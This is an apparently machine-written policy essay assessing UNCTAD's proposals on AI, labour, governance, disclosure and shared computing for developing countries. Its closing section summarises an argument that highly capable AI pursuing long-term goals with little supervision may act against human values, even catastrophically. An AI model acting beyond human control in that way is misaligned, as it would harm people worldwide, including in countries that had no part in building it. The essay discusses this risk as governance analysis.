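UNCTAD wants workers to help design the AI systems they will use, and governments to pay for retraining and teach digital skills. It also gives unions a large role in bargaining over how AI changes work. To influence the technology itself, it recommends research funding, public procurement and tax incentives for AI that complements labour.

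The last group is difficult because officials can't reliably tell in advance whether a tool will augment workers or automate their work. The call-centre assistant could do either, depending on how many people the company decides to employ. Even the ILO's researchers gave up a simple division between the two, partly because it left a "big unknown" category of occupations. A tax credit for AI that complements labour would probably go to any supplier that could describe its product that way.

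UNCTAD points out that some countries tax capital less than labour, which rewards a firm for buying a machine even when a worker would do the job as cheaply. Ending that advantage is a better option than favouring particular AI tools, because governments wouldn't have to guess which ones will help workers. The change would have less effect in countries where most people work informally and pay little tax on their wages.

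Governments can also set conditions on how the AI they buy is used. In Kenya, the health company Access Afya has a chatbot that gathers patients' symptoms and suggests what to do, but a clinician must approve each suggestion before the patient sees it. A health ministry could put the same rule in a contract and check that the supplier follows it. In a district with no clinicians, though, the rule would protect no jobs and could leave patients without advice.

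Retraining is the least controversial proposal, but it needs money. The World Bank finds that employers or workers pay for most mid-career training, and that few people in developing countries have social insurance. Someone who loses a clerical job there may have little to live on while retraining.

A country that imports its AI has even less control over its design. Angel González Sanz, who supervised the 2025 report, conceded at an UNCTAD press conference in June 2025 that only a few countries would be able to influence AI's development significantly in the near future, but he said many more could influence how their economies use it. His view is more realistic than Sirimanne and Fu's call to redirect investment, which is mainly relevant to governments and investors in a few rich countries and China.

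Adapting other people's models is a middle way. PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya, answers mothers' questions using a Swahili model that developers built from Meta's open-weight Llama. In a trial at 40 health facilities, women with access to the service learned more and sought care more often. But adaptation also costs money, and the funder helps decide what gets built. A foreign foundation paid for the Swahili data used by MkulimaGPT, a Tanzanian chatbot that diagnoses maize diseases.

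Developing countries have more direct power over conditions for the AI industry's own workers on their territory. Companies need people to label images, rank chatbots' answers and remove disturbing material. UNCTAD reports that some data workers in countries such as Kenya and Uganda work up to 10 hours a day for less than $2 an hour, and that many data workers in India and Kenya have degrees. Labour law can set minimum pay and limit hours for these jobs without anyone having to predict how the technology will develop. Companies may move the work to a country with weaker rules, so neighbouring governments would do better to act together.

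### Are narrow models the better bet?

Sirimanne and Fu would rather see money spent on narrower models, such as ones that assist radiologists or predict natural disasters, than on the pursuit of AGI. They have a point about cost and reliability, since a small model with one task can run offline and is easier to test. The World Bank describes one such app, Nuru, which identifies diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers do. In another case, a small specialised model detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a far larger one did.

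But general models now do much of what Sirimanne and Fu want from AI. They praise AI tutoring, and Rori, the cheap maths tutor that did so well in Ghana, runs on a large model in the cloud. So does Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use it even if they can't read. Research on large models also makes small ones better. In 2022 a model needed 540 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to match the first ChatGPT, but by 2024 it needed only 3.8 billion. Cutting investment in general models could therefore slow progress on the cheap tools that poor countries need.

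Medical diagnosis, one of their main examples, has moved in the same direction. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's MAI-DxO system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. MAI-DxO is a specialised product that, as Microsoft described it in 2025, coordinates general-purpose language models. The study doesn't show how the system would perform in a rural clinic that can't carry out the tests it orders.

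"Overhyped" is no longer a good description of general AI. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, with a computer-checked proof that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own disproof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the core of which an internal Claude model had found with no human input. General models still have serious weaknesses at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task taken from its work. Investors may still lose a lot of money, but the research they funded has produced much more than Sirimanne and Fu expected.

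Sirimanne and UNCTAD's concern for workers becomes more urgent if general AI keeps improving. UNCTAD cites one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1% a year to US productivity over a decade, partly because it will do poorly on complex tasks that depend on context. That estimate looks less safe now, and so does any plan that relies on AI continuing to assist workers rather than replace them.

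## Why does UNCTAD say developing countries are left out of AI governance, and what does it propose?

UNCTAD says that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no part in the main international efforts to govern AI. The number comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), written by a group of experts that formed in October 2023. They chose seven initiatives and counted how many of them each UN member had joined:

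- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted an AI convention for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, which runs joint research on responsible AI (2022)
- a G7 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for advanced AI (2023)
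- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the summit that followed (2024)

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven. This is partly because one of the seven was a G7 statement, which only G7 members could join. Other countries could join six at most, and most could join five at most because they don't belong to the G20 either.

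The experts also left out three texts with much wider backing. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. If the sample had included these, few if any countries would have scored zero. The sample also excludes regional work, such as anything the African Union does on AI.

### How 118 countries went missing

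The advisory body wrote that 118 countries were "parties to none" of the sampled initiatives, and UNCTAD's 2025 report stays close to that. The publicity was less precise from the start. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* describes a UN press release that already described the 118 as missing altogether. In April 2025, a UN news story about UNCTAD's report said they were "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". Grynspan (2025), in *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable*, called them "absent from major global AI governance discussions" that October.

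This is wrong, because all 118 countries had seats in the General Assembly when it discussed AI in 2024. UNCTAD's policy brief of June 2025, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, says more accurately that many developing countries have "limited influence" over where AI is going.

Of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 48 had joined nothing on the list, while all 29 countries in the Western group had joined at least one item. UNCTAD lists no African or Latin American country among those that signed the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, in September 2024.

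But joining more declarations wouldn't give a country much control over AI. In 2024 the California Senate passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their systems down. The governor vetoed it. His decision probably mattered more to AI companies than the signatures of most national governments, because many of the companies are based in California. Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence show that only 9 of the 118 countries were among the top 60 AI nations. An AI company would lose little if the other 109 shut it out.

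A lack of expertise is also a problem. UNCTAD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence for inclusive and sustainable development* (2025) reports that one panellist at a ministerial round table in October 2025 said developing countries often lacked AI laws and any effective way to enforce them. Such a government can sign an agreement and still have nobody who can tell whether a company is complying. The shortage is therefore mainly of influence and expertise, which the figure of 118 does not measure.

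### What Sirimanne asked for

Sirimanne's main UN speech on AI was milder than UNCTAD's later publicity. She told the CSTD on 17 April 2024 that generative AI might be a pivotal moment in human development, and listed worries about misuse, jobs, discrimination and surveillance (Sirimanne, 2024, *Introduction of the Report of the Secretary-General*).

Her main concern was that global corporations increasingly hold the largest data sets, and therefore the capacity to analyse them. She called platform regulation "essential" because people reach many services through platforms, whose algorithms also affect how misinformation spreads. She also said that 91% of people in Europe were online, compared with 37% in Africa.

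Sirimanne said that most people now accepted the need for rules but disagreed about whether companies should regulate themselves or governments should pass binding laws. She didn't take a side, but suggested that the CSTD could provide "a space for a dialogue on data and AI" to make national and international approaches more consistent. This was an official speech introducing a report that drew on information from 38 organisations, so it may not show everything she thought. Her reported remarks in 2021 were much more critical of companies.

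She went further a year later. In their April 2025 article, Sirimanne and Fu wrote that the UN could "help shape global regulations" through bodies such as the CSTD. The version in the Taipei Times gives four priorities:

- Transparency: people should be able to find out how an AI system reaches its decisions.
- Data sovereignty: individuals and countries should control their own data.
- Harm prevention: governments should ban uses of AI that undermine human rights.
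- Equitable access: poorer countries should be able to use the technology too.

These are reasonable aims, but data sovereignty covers both a person's control over their data, which may protect them from their own government, and a country's control, which may give that government more power over them. Sirimanne and Fu don't say which should take priority when the two conflict, though they name mass surveillance as one of the harms they want to stop, and states carry out a lot of it.

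### Making AI companies report on themselves

UNCTAD's most detailed proposal is a public disclosure system for companies that deploy large AI systems. It is modeled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies publish information about matters such as pollution and working conditions alongside their accounts.

A company would assess how its system affects the environment, jobs, human rights, safety and inclusion, before and after release. It would then publish the results and explain how the system makes decisions and what data it uses. Auditors would check the reports, and a certification scheme would confirm that the company met agreed standards. Reporting would be voluntary at first and become compulsory once the standards were good enough. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or limits on where they could deploy their systems.

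The companies would pay for most of this. UNCTAD worries that small firms, unlike large ones, would struggle with the cost, and says they may need help, especially in developing countries. It also accepts that too much regulation could hold back innovation.

Enforcement is harder. UNCTAD points out that many stock exchanges require companies to publish ESG reports or explain why they haven't, but an exchange can only require this of companies listed on it. UNCTAD suggests discussing common requirements at the CSTD and other UN forums, but these forums can't fine companies. Enforcement would therefore fall to national regulators, and only those with large markets have much leverage over the biggest companies.

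ESG reporting is also an awkward model. Critics complain that companies choose measures that flatter them and that rating firms often disagree about the same company. AI reporting could easily be worse, because carbon dioxide can at least be measured in the same unit everywhere. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that the main international standards organisations had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but still had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. Auditors can't certify that a system is fair without an agreed definition of fairness. Effects on jobs would be hard to assess too, as with the call-centre assistant.

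It would be better to start with what companies can measure, such as energy use, serious incidents and the results of safety tests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for some of this. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he called on major AI companies to disclose their environmental footprints.

Developing countries could benefit from disclosure even without a global agreement. If the European Union makes a company publish a safety assessment, a regulator in Ghana can read it for free. The assessment might not cover the languages or conditions that matter in Ghana, so Ghana has good reason to want a say in what it covers.

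### Sharing computers, models and skills

UNCTAD also wants governments to build a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where researchers from many countries use the same expensive machines. The AI version could be several linked centres, since computers are easier to spread across sites than a particle collider. Researchers whose own countries couldn't afford the equipment would be able to use it.

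UNCTAD hopes the facility would counterbalance the technology giants, but this is unlikely. By UNCTAD's figures, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside the defence department spent $1.5 billion and the European Commission $1.1 billion. UNCTAD doesn't say how much the facility would cost or how members would split the cost. Chips also go out of date much faster than a collider, so members would have to keep paying. Nvidia had 90% of the market for the most important type of AI chip in late 2024, so it and the US government would have a good deal of power over the project.

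A smaller facility that wouldn't need to compete with OpenAI makes more sense. It could help universities adapt open-weight models to local languages or test medical tools. Grynspan suggested something closer to this in October 2025, when she said that countries unable to build their own infrastructure might share some of it by region. UNCTAD also suggests that developing countries negotiate with cloud companies as a group. This would cost much less than building a laboratory, and the companies would have a commercial reason to agree.

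UNCTAD also proposes open innovation, which means sharing data, software and models so that people elsewhere can build on them. It wants to link the existing collections, give them common standards and check their quality and security. Companies already release much of this material because they find it useful to do so, but somebody would have to pay for the checks.

This idea is in tension with data sovereignty. A government that wants to keep control of its citizens' health records can't also put them in an open collection, though it might let approved researchers use them under supervision. Finding such arrangements is part of the CSTD's work on data governance.

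To build skills, UNCTAD proposes a centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and connects them with experts. It also wants developing countries to teach each other through regional research centres, joint projects and AI provisions in trade agreements. One African programme already runs four research networks and two university laboratories.

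Of UNCTAD's international proposals, capacity-building is the most likely to be funded, because training creates customers for corporate donors and influence for donor governments. The countries receiving help, however, risk learning mainly to use the donor's products. In September 2024 Google's chief executive announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world. The advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund got less support that month, when governments asked only for "voluntary financing options". At the October 2025 round table, South Korea described an AI hub for Asia and the Pacific, and Türkiye offered to mentor its neighbours. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building.

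### What has happened since the report

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that asked the CSTD to set up a working group on data governance. UNCTAD says the group has 27 governments and 27 non-government members. It can recommend principles for governing data and ways to connect national systems, share the benefits of data, and move data safely across borders. This is roughly the dialogue on data that Sirimanne had suggested five months before the compact, though there is no public evidence that her speech led to the group.

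The United States was wary of the working group on data governance from the beginning. According to UNCTAD's record, its delegation asked at the first meeting for a separate discussion of the group's terms of reference and argued against an interim report. CSTD's *Working Group on Data Governance Terms of Reference* (2025) require the group to report on its progress to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. Developing countries have seats on the group, but it gives advice and does not make rules.

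At UNCTAD's conference in October 2025, member states adopted the Geneva Consensus. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session* says the consensus urges stronger cooperation on technology and practical help for developing countries. Every member had a say in it, but its call for cooperation doesn't oblige anyone to fund it.

AI was the theme of the CSTD's next two meetings. In November 2025 the Gambia's ambassador chaired a preparatory panel, where Moreno (2025, *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development*) called for innovation policy to guide AI's development. The annual session in April 2026 drew more than 700 registered participants from 95 countries, according to CSTD (2026). They discussed the digital divide and the concentration of technological power, and helped prepare for a larger meeting in July.

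That meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries took part, according to a speech in ICT4Peace (2026). If nearly all of them were UN members, at least 95 of the 118 countries that UNCTAD describes as left out must have attended. UNCTAD should therefore stop using the figure of 118 to describe who takes part in discussions.

Developing countries also helped run the process. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) notes that the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led the preparations, and a United Nations transcript shows that Gabon's digital minister co-chaired one of the sessions. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* lists computing power, skills and open-source models among the topics, which are close to what UNCTAD had asked for.

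The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report at the same meeting. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, according to UN News' *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (2026). The panel could matter more to poorer countries than another declaration would, because it gives them expert advice that they couldn't easily afford and that doesn't come from an AI company.

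The Dialogue can't make rules. *Guterres* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that he said in Shanghai later that month, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Most nations now have a seat in the Dialogue, but it has little authority over AI companies. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reported that Guterres had called for a global framework with independent oversight, to be agreed within a year. This would be a much bigger step than the Dialogue, and a year is very little time for almost 200 governments to agree on anything binding.

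Smaller groups move faster. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Because only six countries were involved, nearly all developing countries had no say in the Paris Call, though they would benefit if it led to better testing.

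The biggest obstacle to binding rules is the United States, where many of the leading companies are based. In *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026), Bloomberg reported that President Donald Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he had said that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

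This is a serious objection to rules that would slow down only American companies, but it is less convincing against a global framework, which would have to bind Chinese companies too. China would also have to accept inspection by outsiders, however, and its contribution to a training network doesn't show that it would. Until both countries see an advantage in common rules, developing countries will probably find it easier to get training and computing time than to gain any control over the most advanced models.

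### Do poorer countries have a stake in controlling advanced AI?

UNCTAD focuses on exclusion and inequality and says little about people losing control of very advanced AI. It mentions in its 2025 report that AI could "evolve into an active agent" and that the room for error may shrink. Its proposed disclosure system would cover safety, but UNCTAD doesn't propose any specific way to keep very advanced AI under control. Sirimanne and Fu treat artificial general intelligence mainly as a waste of money.

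Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that this is a mistake. They are concerned with systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Developers cannot guarantee that such systems will act in line with human values. Abungu and colleagues think a catastrophe caused by one could go as far as human extinction, and it would also kill people in countries that had no part in building the system.

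Less extreme failures could also do more damage in poorer countries. Many have weak state institutions, and some have armed conflicts that AI weapons could make deadlier. Abungu and colleagues cite the earlier case of Myanmar, where the share of people online rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. The internet brought information and business opportunities, but people also used it to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. AI is a more powerful technology and could spread just as quickly to places that are no better prepared.

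Governments of developing countries don't need their own AI laboratories to ask for independent testing or prompt warnings about dangerous incidents, and they can make those demands together with others. A health minister with too few nurses may have more urgent concerns, and Abungu and colleagues accept that existing problems take up most of these governments' attention and money. But the recent progress of general AI makes it harder to postpone AI governance.

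Tighter control of the most dangerous AI models conflicts with what UNCTAD wants on access. Poorer countries gain from open-weight models, but nobody can recall one once people have downloaded it. Tighter control could protect those countries, but it could also become an excuse to keep useful models from them. Governments will have to decide which models are too dangerous to release openly, and developing countries have good reason to want a part in that decision.
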